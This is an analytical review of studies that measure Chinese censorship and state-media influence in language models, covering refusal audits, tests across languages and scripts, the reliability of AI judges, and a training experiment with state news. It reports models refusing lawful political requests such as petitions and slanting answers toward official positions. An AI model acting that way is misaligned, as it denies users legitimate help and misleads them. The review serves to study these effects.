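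Pan and Xu's comparison also covers few developers. Their regressions treat each question as an observation, so the margins of error reflect the choice of questions and not the choice of companies. The relabelling test that Liu and colleagues used on their eight models gives a better idea of the uncertainty. There are 126 ways to label four of Pan and Xu's nine models "Chinese", and only the correct one selects the four with the highest refusal rates, so the chance of this happening by luck is 0.8%. But three of the five American models come from OpenAI and the other two are versions of Llama 2. Counting each family once leaves four Chinese developers and two American ones, which raises the chance to 1 in 15, or about 7%. The gap in refusals is probably real, but the evidence comes from few companies, and most of the models date from 2023.

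### Changing only the country

A stricter control question changes only the country. In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested requests for help with lawful political activity, such as organising a petition or writing a statement against a policy, changing only the names of the cities and the government. Four recent Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of the same requests about a foreign democracy, and 28.5% of those about invented places. Kimi, for instance, drew up a plan for a petition in Canada but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese.

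Missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation. Helping with a petition in Guangzhou doesn't require knowing about a censored event, and the models had shown that they could do the task. The training data could still matter, since a model might learn from ordinary text that petitions in China lead to trouble.

The pattern of refusals is also some evidence against general caution as the explanation. Averaged over all the settings, the models refused 23.6% of requests to express support for the government, but 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of it. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors target collective action more than criticism. A model trained only to avoid controversy would be unlikely to refuse a request to organise a peaceful rally in favour of the government.

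American models showed the same pattern more weakly, with a 22.9-point gap between China and a democracy. Subtracting this from the Chinese models' 62-point gap leaves about 39 points. That difference is larger than the 18.4-point estimate Liu and colleagues got from harmful requests, and it does not depend on matching different requests for severity. However, it comes from only four Chinese and four American models.

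### A screen of 46 models

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) covered far more models, 46 from 28 developers. Frank wrote 32 questions on eight Chinese topics and paired each with a Western or other foreign parallel. The Tiananmen questions are paired with ones about Kent State, the Ohio university where National Guard troops shot student protesters in 1970. Xinjiang is paired with the American internment of Japanese Americans, and Tibet with Western Sahara. A model's score is the percentage of Chinese questions it censored minus the percentage of parallel questions it censored.

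Eight models returned too many errors to use. Of the other 38, Baidu's ERNIE and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B both scored +74 points, Amazon's Nova +38, and a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan +21. Four more scored between 10 and 20 points: DeepSeek v3.1, a Tencent model, Palmyra from the American company Writer, and Solar from South Korea's Upstage. Another 29 scored within 10 points of zero, including all the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok models that Frank tested and several Chinese ones. Zhipu's GLM-4.5-air scored −10, meaning it censored the parallels slightly more.

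Most, but not all, of the largest effects are in Chinese models. Chinese regulation alone does not easily explain three of the eight highest scores. Frank suggests that Nova may have picked up the behaviour from its training data.

These results replaced those of an earlier run, which used only eight questions of each kind and gave very different results. Between the two runs, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 fell from +88 to +9, DeepSeek v3-0324 from +75 to −3, and a model from the Chinese developer MiniMax from +61 to 0, while ERNIE rose from −50 to +74. Eight models appeared to censor the Western topics more than the Chinese ones in the first run, but this pattern disappeared in the second.

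Frank attributes the reversals to noise. With eight questions, one changed answer moves the score by 12.5 points, compared with about 3 points with 32. But if the first eight questions were among the later 32, the choice of questions cannot explain everything. ERNIE's first score of −50 means that it censored four more parallels than Chinese questions. If it answered those eight the same way again, its score on all 32 could reach only +62.5, even if it censored all 24 remaining Chinese questions and none of their parallels. Either ERNIE answered some of the same questions differently, or the first eight were not part of the larger set.

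Part of the reason may be that Frank reached the models through OpenRouter, a routing service of the kind that CEIAS warned can give varying answers. Several of the unusable models were Qwen models, and Frank thinks their errors may come from extra filtering by the API. If so, leaving them out removed some of the most heavily censored services from the results. Liu and colleagues counted such blocks as refusals, which measures what users experience but doesn't separate the effects of filtering from those of training.

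It is also unclear how much of the score reflects refusals. In Frank's own tests, Qwen3-8B refused only 12.5% of English questions, which is hard to reconcile with a score of +74 unless the score includes steered answers.

Frank also wrote questions at four levels of hostility, from neutral to provocative, which helps distinguish censorship training from general safety tuning. Chinese models refused even plain factual questions, such as what happened at Tiananmen Square. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only hostile versions, such as one calling Xi Jinping an authoritarian dictator. Apparently Phi-4 was reacting to the tone of the questions, while the Chinese models were reacting to the topic.

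### How reliable the graders are

Researchers agree fairly well on what counts as a refusal. Liu and colleagues used AI reviewers that agreed almost perfectly with human coders (0.94, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). Steered answers are much harder to grade, and most audits now use another language model to grade them.

Frank compared a human grader with several AI judges on 96 answers. They agreed on broad categories, such as whether an answer was a refusal or an invention, nearly 90% of the time. With eight finer categories, two of the judges agreed with the human only 54% to 57% of the time. The human classified 16% of the answers as evasion in line with the party's position, while Claude Haiku 4.5 classified 32% that way and Gemini 2.5 Flash 45%. The human agreed on only 14 of the 43 answers that Gemini labelled this way, and considered about half of the others partly factual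 and about a fifth accurate.

The judges agreed closely on the answers about Tiananmen and much less on those about the Uyghurs. But Frank took these 96 answers from an experiment that had altered the models' internal activity. This may have made the answers unusually ambiguous, so the error rates may not apply to ordinary answers.

Yang and colleagues found the opposite error in their study of image descriptions. Their two AI judges were usually right when they labeled an answer steered, but they missed more than half of the answers that a majority of human experts labeled steered. The experts agreed only moderately with one another. Chinese models steered 3.2 times as often as non-Chinese models by one AI judge's count, but about 1.6 times as often by the other judge's count and the human majority's.

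An AI judge can therefore overestimate or underestimate steering, depending on the instructions and the material. The error matters most when it affects one group of models more than the other. For example, if a judge treats any official Chinese phrase as propaganda, most of its false alarms will be for Chinese models.

### Whether Western models are a clean baseline

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) gives further reasons to doubt that Western models are a neutral baseline. The Board asked ten commercial models to write flyers and poems criticising the governments and leaders of five countries that restrict political speech (China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Turkey and Cambodia) and five that do not (the United States, Britain, Japan, Taiwan and Chile). It sent the requests from Australia to models hosted mainly in the United States. On average, the models refused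 34% of the requests about restrictive countries and 14% of those about the others.

The ten models included DeepSeek, so these averages do not describe Western models alone. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* lists DeepSeek, Claude and Llama among the models that drove the gap. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that among the American models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. Llama 4 Maverick also refused all five about Xi, but it wrote all five about Turkey's president, although Turkey was on the restrictive list. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for critical material.

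The choice of baseline can therefore decide the result. On flyers about Xi, no Chinese model could refuse more often than Claude Sonnet 4, so a comparison with Claude would show no effect of censorship training. A comparison with Grok 4 Fast would make every refusal look like an effect of that training. The Board also used only a few prompts (seven, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*), so the figures for individual models are rough.

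Western models are a reasonable baseline for factual questions, but a poor one for requests to write political criticism or organise protests. The American models in Pan and Xu's study refused at most 2.8% of requests for information, and nearly all the American models in Frank's screen treated Chinese topics and their parallels alike. Even in the Board's test, the models were not significantly more likely to refuse to give opinions about restrictive governments than about permissive ones.

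The Board could not tell whether American models hold back on these requests because of training data, post-training, deliberate restrictions or a combination. Some of the models' replies cited local laws or danger to the people involved, but the Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable.

The reason American models are reluctant to criticise Xi affects how to compare them with Chinese models. If models generally learn that criticising him can endanger people, a Chinese model would refuse some of these requests even without censorship training, so it is correct to subtract the American refusal rate from the Chinese one. If American models instead learned their reluctance from Chinese state media, the subtraction hides some of the state's influence.

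We should also expect models from different countries to differ somewhat even without censorship. Liu and colleagues cite *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), by Buyl and colleagues, for the finding that models from different parts of the world take different ideological positions. A Chinese model may favour the Chinese government's view partly for the same reasons that an American one favours liberal democracy.

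### Audits from autumn 2026

The German company Aleph Alpha published a larger audit on 28 September 2026. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), the company asked 967 hand-picked questions on topics that are sensitive in China. An automated grader recorded whether each answer was balanced, repeated the official position, evaded the question or refused. Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers between 17% and 41% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 70% of the time, and Mistral Small, a French model, 92%. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the questions.

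The Chinese models gave mostly balanced answers to questions unrelated to China, which is further evidence against a general lack of ability. But some steering appeared in these answers too, as CEIAS had found earlier. When asked about censorship in the United States, Qwen 3.6 ended its answer by defending China's management of the internet.

Aleph Alpha sells AI to governments and companies as an alternative to foreign models, so it has a commercial interest in a large gap. The size of the gap also depends heavily on which Western model is used as the baseline. In Aleph Alpha's results, Claude is 29 points above the best Chinese model but 22 points below Mistral, although neither Claude nor Mistral has to satisfy the Chinese regulator.

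Another model in the audit, Nemotron Cascade 2 from the American chipmaker Nvidia, followed the party line in 17% of its answers. Aleph Alpha attributes this to the model's training data, in which DeepSeek and Qwen had generated about 3,500 of the 9.3 million examples. That is about 0.04% of the data, which seems very little to cause such an effect unless those examples covered the audit's topics. Aleph Alpha did not retrain the model without those examples, so its explanation remains a guess. If it is right, some Western models now show effects of Chinese censorship training, which makes them a poor control group.

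*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a broader study for the testing company Vals AI, asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of questions in several languages, and varied the information the models had about the user. It scored the answers from −1 to +1 for "pro-China lean". An answer counts as leaning towards China if it agrees with official positions, describes the government in ways that a Western liberal democrat would find favourable, or supports state authority. The score measures political outlook, which training data and culture can also shape, so a high score is weak evidence of censorship training.

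The audits do not always rank the Chinese models in the same order. *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs*, a small audit on the forum LessWrong, gave Alibaba's Qwen3-32B a far lower bias score than MiniMax-M2.7. In Frank's screen, a smaller Qwen3 model had one of the two highest scores and the MiniMax model scored zero. The two audits tested different versions of the models and measured different things, so both may be right. The LessWrong audit also used a judge closely related to the model it found least biased.

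Not all the Chinese models Ozerov tested defended the government. When he asked whether China violates human rights, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and said that the United Nations and others had documented the violations extensively. Zhipu and DeepSeek have the same regulator, so the existence of the rules cannot explain why Zhipu's model gave this answer while DeepSeek's refused most of Aleph Alpha's questions.

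## What the language of the question reveals

Asking one model the same question in Chinese and in English keeps the weights and the developer's training the same, unlike comparing a Chinese model with an American one. If the model draws mainly on text in the language of the question, changing the language works much like changing the corpus. Any difference between the answers would then come from the text, because the post-training is the same for both.

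Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) built several tests on this reasoning in *State media control influences large language models*. They expected it to work well for Chinese because Chinese shares few tokens with English. Earlier research they cite found that models give more consistent factual answers across two languages when the languages share more vocabulary.

### How the reasoning can fail

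To see what the comparison measures, suppose a model's favourability towards the Chinese government depends on the slant of the Chinese text it learned from (Z), the slant of the English text (E) and whatever post-training adds in each language (P). Let w be the weight on text in the language of the question and 1 − w the weight on text in the other language.

answer in Chinese = wZ + (1 − w)E + P(Chinese)

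answer in English = wE + (1 − w)Z + P(English)

gap = (2w − 1)(Z − E) + P(Chinese) − P(English)

If w is 1, the gap captures the whole difference between the two bodies of text, but if w is 0.7, it captures only 40%. If w is 0.5, it captures none of the difference, even though Chinese text still contributes half of the text's influence on every answer. Models carry knowledge from one language to another, so the gap probably understates the influence of Chinese text.

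The post-training terms cancel only if post-training works equally well in both languages, which it may not. Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute notes in TechCrunch's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* that safeguards do not work equally well across languages. The tester whose results prompted the article suspected a "generalization failure", in which a model doesn't fully apply in Chinese what it learned to do in English. Conversely, a Chinese model's censorship training in Chinese could carry over only partly to English.

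A model may also infer from the language who is asking. Ozerov tested part of this idea by adding an instruction that the model was working inside a company in a particular country. Placing the company in the United States generally made answers less favourable to China, and some models were more favourable when it was in mainland China. The instruction changed neither the training text nor the weights, so some models evidently adjust their political answers to their presumed audience. They may have learned this from the corpus, since most Chinese text addresses Chinese readers, or from post-training that rewards answers users like.

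Even the part of the gap that comes from text reflects more than state control. MIT Sloan describes a study by Lu and colleagues in which both OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE gave answers with a more interdependent social orientation in Chinese and a more independent one in English. The American and Chinese models shifted in the same direction on cultural questions, so some difference between languages would exist without any censorship.

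When a chat service searches the web, the language of the question also affects which pages it finds. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested 11 chatbots on false claims spread by Chinese state media or pro-China users. It attributes the difference between their English and Mandarin answers to the sources and systems the chatbots rely on in each language. The results of such a test therefore depend on what is on the web today as well as on the training data.

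### Western models asked in Chinese

Developers of Western models do not have to satisfy the Chinese regulator, so if their models favour the Chinese government more when questioned in Chinese, censorship training is an unlikely reason.

In November 2023, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about political leaders, institutions and systems in English and Chinese. They translated each answer into the other language so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in a single language, without knowing which answer came from the Chinese-language question. For 70 questions about China, the assistants judged that answer more favourable 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions about other subjects, they did so 52.8% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The result for other subjects makes it unlikely that GPT-3.5 is simply more positive in Chinese, or that translation makes Chinese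 answers seem more favourable.

The 75.3% measures how often the Chinese answer won, not by how much. A model whose Chinese answers were always slightly warmer would score higher than one that usually gave equivalent answers but occasionally recited propaganda.

Waight and colleagues then used language models as judges to compare answers to 828 questions about six countries. On China, the judges preferred the answer to the Chinese-language question 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The gap was larger in each company's bigger model, so a poor command of Chinese is not a good explanation. Results were similar for people's real questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, 822 from ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites.

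Answers about Britain and the United States were not clearly more favourable in either language, but on Russia and North Korea the answer to the Chinese question was the more favourable one 53.5% to 77.8% of the time. State media support for friendly governments is a more natural explanation than national pride in Chinese text, which might explain warmth towards China but would hardly extend to North Korea. Chinese writers might also view Russia and North Korea more kindly for reasons of their own.

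A comparison across countries tests the national pride explanation more directly. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, excluding China, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their official language. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet about 134 questions per country, in both English and the local language. If people everywhere wrote more favourably about their own government, answers in the local language should be more favourable everywhere. They were more favourable mainly for countries with little press freedom, such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam. For countries with the most press freedom, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the local language were slightly more critical.

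Several checks support this pattern:

- Asking about the United States in the same languages did not produce it, so it does not reflect a general warmth in those languages.
- Replacing English with Spanish as the language of comparison preserved it, so hostile English coverage of authoritarian states is not the whole explanation. Replacing English with Chinese also preserved it, except in Claude Sonnet.
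- Five other measures of censorship and media freedom gave similar results, with a weaker relationship for the measure of a government's technical capacity to censor.

Questions about named leaders showed much smaller differences, particularly in the Claude models, which tend to avoid judging politicians.

The comparison is still a correlation between countries. Countries with little press freedom also tend to differ from others in wealth, form of government and how much people write online. In a language with few independent websites, official pages may dominate the corpus even if the state deletes nothing. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their studies has other possible explanations, and they rely on all six studies together, including their experiments with training data.

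The pattern also appears in models newer than those in the published tests. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the same researchers report that GPT-5.5 shows it. Their *Model Audit* repeated the China questions on nine newer models and found that all nine gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

### Two scripts for one language

Translation can change the tone of a question. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) reduced this problem by comparing Chinese in Simplified characters, which mainland China uses, with Chinese in Traditional characters, which Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use. A question can have the same words and grammar in both scripts, but computers store many of the characters under different codes, so a model receives different input. If the model associates each script with the content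 usually written in it, questions in Simplified characters should produce answers closer to what Chinese censors permit.

Between November 2024 and January 2025, Ahmed and colleagues asked seven Western models to "tell me about" 1,147 subjects that are censored or sensitive in China, including 500 political prisoners. They used 491 ordinary nouns as controls and asked each question ten times in Simplified characters and ten times in Traditional characters. When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, for example, ChatGPT described their festivals, music and farming and mentioned "tense relations" with Han people, but in Traditional characters it described camps, surveillance and genocide.

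To measure such differences, Ahmed and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish articles in Baidu Baike, a censored online encyclopedia, from articles in Chinese Wikipedia. When they tested it on news, it correctly labelled 93% of 3,007 Chinese state media articles as censored and 87% of 2,032 articles from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* as uncensored. They take this as a sign that it detects censorship and not just the style of the two encyclopedias. But state media and the *New York Times* also differ in style, choice of subjects and political outlook, so the classifier may partly be detecting whether a text comes from a mainland institution.

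For questions asked in Chinese, the classifier labelled significantly more Simplified than Traditional answers as censored in four of the seven models: GPT-4o, two Gemini models and Llama 3.2. Llama also showed a significant difference on the ordinary nouns, so the difference was specific to sensitive subjects in only three models. For the Claude models, the classifier labelled almost no Simplified answers as censored, but a substantial share of Traditional ones.

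The researchers also compared refusals, the strength of positive and negative sentiment, and the words the models associated with each subject. They report evidence of censorship bias in every model, but they counted a model as biased if at least one measure showed a significant difference. For questions in Chinese, 17 of the 28 combinations of model and measure showed significant differences on the sensitive subjects, and 8 did on the ordinary nouns. Chance alone would produce one or two, so the scripts evidently lead to different answers even on harmless subjects. The higher count for sensitive subjects is still some evidence of an effect of censorship, but there were also more sensitive subjects than ordinary nouns, which made differences easier to detect.

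The refusals are hard to reconcile with the explanation. Across all seven models, questions about sensitive subjects produced 9,835 refusals in Traditional characters and 7,850 in Simplified, although one might expect more caution in the mainland's script. Ahmed and colleagues count a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of censorship bias, but sexual subjects caused the most refusals, which points to general safety tuning. This tuning apparently does not work equally well even in two scripts for one language. The assumption that post-training stays fixed is therefore doubtful, even in this carefully matched comparison.

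The researchers also asked questions in English and told the models to answer in one of the two scripts. This reduced the differences in most models but did not remove them, so the language of the answer seems to matter as well as the language of the question.

Ozerov tested newer models and found that questions in Simplified Chinese consistently produced slightly more pro-China answers than questions in Traditional Chinese. The difference was much larger in multiple-choice questions. A small difference may mean that models share most of what they learn between the scripts. Much Traditional text also reflects Taiwan's own politics and its dispute with Beijing, so it isn't a neutral baseline.

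### Larger gaps in Chinese models

The language gap in Western models can serve as a baseline for Chinese models if it shows roughly the effect of Chinese web text without censorship training. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) asked two American and two Chinese models to write letters, reports, stories and other texts about 60 political issues, half about China and half about the United States. Each model received 36,000 requests, split equally between English and Chinese. Another language model, chosen for its agreement with human graders, rated the stance of each text.

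The table shows the percentage of texts that were entirely favourable. The last column is a difference-in-differences, the increase on Chinese issues minus the increase on American ones.

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | Increase on China issues | Increase on US issues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 22.1% | 16.1 points | 8.3 points | 7.8 points |
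| Llama 3.3 | 7.0% | 16.7% | 9.7 points | 5.1 points | 4.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9% | 30.2% | 19.3 points | 5.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Qwen3 | 6.3% | 29.5% | 23.2 points | 5.1 points | 18.1 points |

Asked in English, Qwen3 was no more likely than the American models to write an entirely favourable text about a Chinese issue. Asked in Chinese, both Chinese models wrote much more favourably about China and more critically about the United States. The share of mostly or entirely critical texts on American issues rose by 11 percentage points in both, but fell slightly in the American models.

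On average, the difference in the last column is about 6 points for the American models and 16 for the Chinese ones. Censorship training could explain the extra 10 points, but so could a larger share of Chinese text in the corpus, because a model that has seen little Chinese has to rely on what it learned in English even when it answers in Chinese. The developer may also have filtered its Chinese text more strictly. With only two models from each country, the gap could be due to chance. Randomly labeling two of the four models as Chinese would pick the two with the largest differences one time in six.

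Ozerov tested a larger set of models, with at least ten from each country, so chance is a less likely explanation. Most models gave more favourable answers in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, and the differences between languages were much larger in the Chinese models. Because the gap also appears with Russian and Spanish, unusually critical English text cannot be its only cause.

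Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1's and GPT-4o's answers in Chinese, and a judge found R1's answer more favourable to China for 99% of the questions. GPT-4o's Chinese answers were already more favourable than its English ones, so whatever it learned from Chinese text explains only part of the difference between its English answers and R1's Chinese ones.

### The same question about 37 countries

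The CEIAS country-swap test consists mostly of questions that do not concern China. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, first in English and almost four weeks later in machine-translated Chinese. The questions ranged from food and geography to elections, minorities and protests. Claude scored each answer from 0 (stayed on the subject) to 3 (barely mentioned the country and resembled official Chinese rhetoric). A score of 2 or more meant that material about China had displaced a substantial part of the answer.

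On the ten topics with the most such answers, and leaving out questions about Taiwan itself, their share rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin. For questions about a country's treatment of its political opposition, it rose from 23% to 65%. The models differed greatly:

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

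Official Chinese text might explain why a model fails to answer a question about the opposition in Kenya, but deleted pages about Chinese protests cannot. Foreign ministry statements about other countries often turn to China's own principles and its wish for cooperation, and a model could learn to do the same. But Alibaba can collect the same public Chinese pages as Zhipu, and its Qwen model showed no gap while Zhipu's GLM-5 had the largest. The Chinese web therefore does not produce the gap by itself. The companies must have selected different text, trained their models differently afterwards, or both.

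The GLM-5 result also shows that judging a Chinese model in English alone can be misleading. GLM-5 looks like the most open of the four in English, and Ozerov's question about human rights, which a newer Zhipu model answered frankly, was also in English. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, similarly found that an earlier Kimi model, K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

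The CEIAS test included no Western models, so it cannot show how much of the rise would occur without Chinese post-training. Each model received each question only once per language, through a service that may have used different hosts on different dates. The scores also came from a single AI judge, which might be more sensitive to official phrases in Chinese. These problems could distort the size of the rise, but they are unlikely to account for an increase from 8% to 62% in one model and none in another.

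### Small gaps and reversed gaps

Qwen may be restricted even though it shows no language gap. When CEIAS asked in English about other countries' policies on Taiwan, Qwen inserted official Chinese framing 86% of the time, more than any of the other three models. It seems to have a narrow set of restrictions that apply in both languages. In the algebra above, a restriction that is equally strong in Chinese and English cancels out, so comparing answers in the two languages cannot detect it.

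In the *Model Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers about China were only slightly more favourable in Chinese than in English, because its English answers already described China's system as "whole-process people's democracy". The Chinese answer was judged more favourable 59% of the time. The audit also leaves out any question that a model refused in either language, and V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the full set. The comparison therefore misses refusals, the behaviour that censorship training is most likely to cause.

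The companion *Cross-Model Audit* places every combination of model and language on one scale so that small gaps do not mislead. It gives each combination a strength, calculated so that the chance of its answer being judged more favourable than another's is its strength divided by the sum of the two. On this scale, V4 Pro is the most pro-China model in both languages. This corrects the ranking but brings back the problem of comparing developers whose corpora and post-training both differ.

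A gap can also run in the opposite direction, with more failures in English than in Chinese. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) tested 17 models on ten questions about Taiwan's status, in English and Traditional Chinese. An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's self-government and avoided Beijing's official phrases. DeepSeek's chat model passed five questions in Chinese and one in English, while Qwen 2.5 and Kimi K2.5 each passed one more in Chinese than in English. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, suggests that Chinese developers deliberately promote Beijing's position to English speakers.

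Training data or chance could explain the results instead. Traditional Chinese text comes largely from Taiwan and Hong Kong, so a model trained on it might well describe Taiwan as self-governing. The numbers are also small. Even for DeepSeek, chance would produce a difference at least as one-sided about one time in eight, assuming its answers differed between the languages on only four questions.

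The direction of the language gap depends on which Chinese text the question draws on, as the corpus explanation predicts. In Western models, the gap is therefore fairly good evidence that Chinese text affects political answers, and the pattern across 37 countries suggests that state control of the media is part of the reason. In Chinese models, the same gap could come from the text, from censorship training that works better in Chinese, or from the model's inference about the user. The size of the gap does not measure the total effect of any of these causes.

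## Adding Chinese state media to a Western model's training

Comparing a model's answers in two languages cannot prove that its training text caused the difference, because the comparison does not vary the text. Waight and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied it. They took a Western model that had seen relatively little Chinese, trained it further on Chinese news, and measured how its answers about China changed. The model never went through censorship training, so the experiment shows how much training text alone can change those answers. Before the experiment, they checked whether Chinese state media appear in the corpora that Western developers use.

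### State media in web data

Waight and colleagues use the term "state-coordinated media" for news that the Chinese state scripted or selected. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that a model from their earlier research classified as printed on the central government's instructions. They also collected 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

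The researchers compared these articles with the roughly 189 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset made from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They scored each document from 0 (none) to 1 (identical) by how many five-word sequences it shared with an official article, and counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. To check this threshold, two research assistants read pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that in 86% of the pairs, one text had copied the other or both had copied a shared source. The other assistant's figure was 95%.

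About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. Pages about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. A model therefore learns about Chinese leaders from text with a much larger official share than the Chinese web as a whole.

Most of the matching pages come from sites other than state media. The researchers could trace only 12.2% of them to a known government or news site, compared with 7.64% of all the Chinese documents. The ten sites with the most matches include a biotech company's and a machine manufacturer's. Many pages repeat only some passages of an official article, often alongside unrelated material. A developer therefore could not exclude official text just by blocking the sites of Xinhua (the state news agency) and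 the *People's Daily* (the Communist Party's newspaper).

The researchers point out that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own site by 41 to 1. This overstates the difference, because it counts copied official text on any site but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1.

A matching page contains official wording but may not endorse it, since a critical article that quotes a party statement at length could also match. But the count misses text that follows the official line in different words, and it covers only two of the many ways the Chinese state shapes the media. Waight and colleagues therefore think that 1.64% is too low as an estimate of state influence. They also suggest that so much official text ends up in training data because state outlets have less need for subscription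 income and often leave their articles free to read, while some independent newspapers charge readers or sue AI companies for using their work.

### Testing what commercial models have memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs of official text in the models' output. Language models memorise a small part of their training data, mostly passages that appear many times. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web pages, and about as many that were typical of the other pages. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the models' continuations with the real ones. They counted a continuation as memorised if changing fewer than 40% of the characters would turn it into the real one.

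The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. One of the memorised phrases lists the slogans of Xi Jinping's "new era", including the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Two Upholds".

Slogans are formulaic, so a model might be able to guess them without having memorised them. To test this, the researchers looked at how each ten-word opening continued elsewhere in CulturaX. Only one continuation appeared for 44% of the ordinary openings, compared with 6.5% of the official ones. Many of the ordinary phrases were copyright notices and disclaimers, which are even more predictable than slogans. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

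The ordinary openings were also more common in CulturaX, typically appearing about 3,500 times in the sample, compared with 89 times for the official ones. If the commercial corpora resembled CulturaX, the models would probably have memorised more of the ordinary phrases. Those corpora may contain more official text than CulturaX does, or the developers may have removed the repetitive disclaimers.

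In a harder test, the researchers took a random three-sentence passage from each of 6,499 articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. The models closely reproduced the second half of a passage in only 50 cases, 26 of them by Claude Opus. Some of these were condolence messages from Xi to foreign leaders, which follow a template that a model could imitate. Others were more specific, such as a 2015 report on an interest rate cut, including the new rates. These tests are good evidence that American companies trained on Chinese state media, but they do not show that the training changed what the models say about politics.

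### The experiment

Waight and colleagues used continued pretraining, which means training an existing model further on raw text. Training a large model from scratch on several mixtures of text would have been ideal but too expensive. They chose the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 because it could write passable Chinese but had seen so little Chinese text that its training data probably contained almost no Chinese state media.

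They trained three copies of the model, each on a different kind of Chinese text:

- **Scripted news:** newspaper articles that the government had scripted.
- **Non-scripted news:** other articles from the state-controlled press, with the same mix of broad topics, years and lengths as the scripted ones.
- **Web text:** random CulturaX documents of similar length, excluding any that overlapped noticeably with state-coordinated media.

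Training on the web text shows the effect of more Chinese text of any kind. Training on non-scripted news adds the effect of a controlled press writing about similar subjects. The difference between the models trained on scripted and non-scripted news is an estimate of what the government's scripts add.

The researchers saved a checkpoint after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. They then gave every checkpoint, and the original Llama 2, the same post-training on 6,706 general instructions and answers, nearly all in English. Because the starting model and the post-training were the same, only the added text could cause a consistent difference between the copies. Comparisons between Chinese and American companies' models cannot isolate the effect of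 training text in this way.

Finally, they asked each checkpoint 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's and chose the one more favourable to China. If the added text had no effect, GPT-4o should choose each checkpoint's answer about half the time.

At the first checkpoint, after 6,400 examples, the model trained on scripted news gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so the total was at most about 3.3 million, a tiny amount by the standards of pretraining. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable. Waight and colleagues report that scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state media and then general Chinese text. Scripted news also had the largest effect when GPT-4o rated each answer separately.

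The table summarises the answers to two of the questions after all 64,000 examples.

| Text added | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government | Yes, "to a certain extent" |
| Web text | Yes, under the Communist Party | Yes, in a "multi-party system" |
| Non-scripted news | No, its political system is "a hybrid" | Yes, but the government may influence the results |
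| Scripted news | No, its system "fully reflects people's democracy" | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |

On the first question, the answers became more favourable in the expected order. On the second, the model trained on non-scripted news was more critical than the model trained on web text, which wrongly said that China has a multi-party electoral system. Single answers vary a lot, so the averages over all 144 questions are better evidence than these examples.

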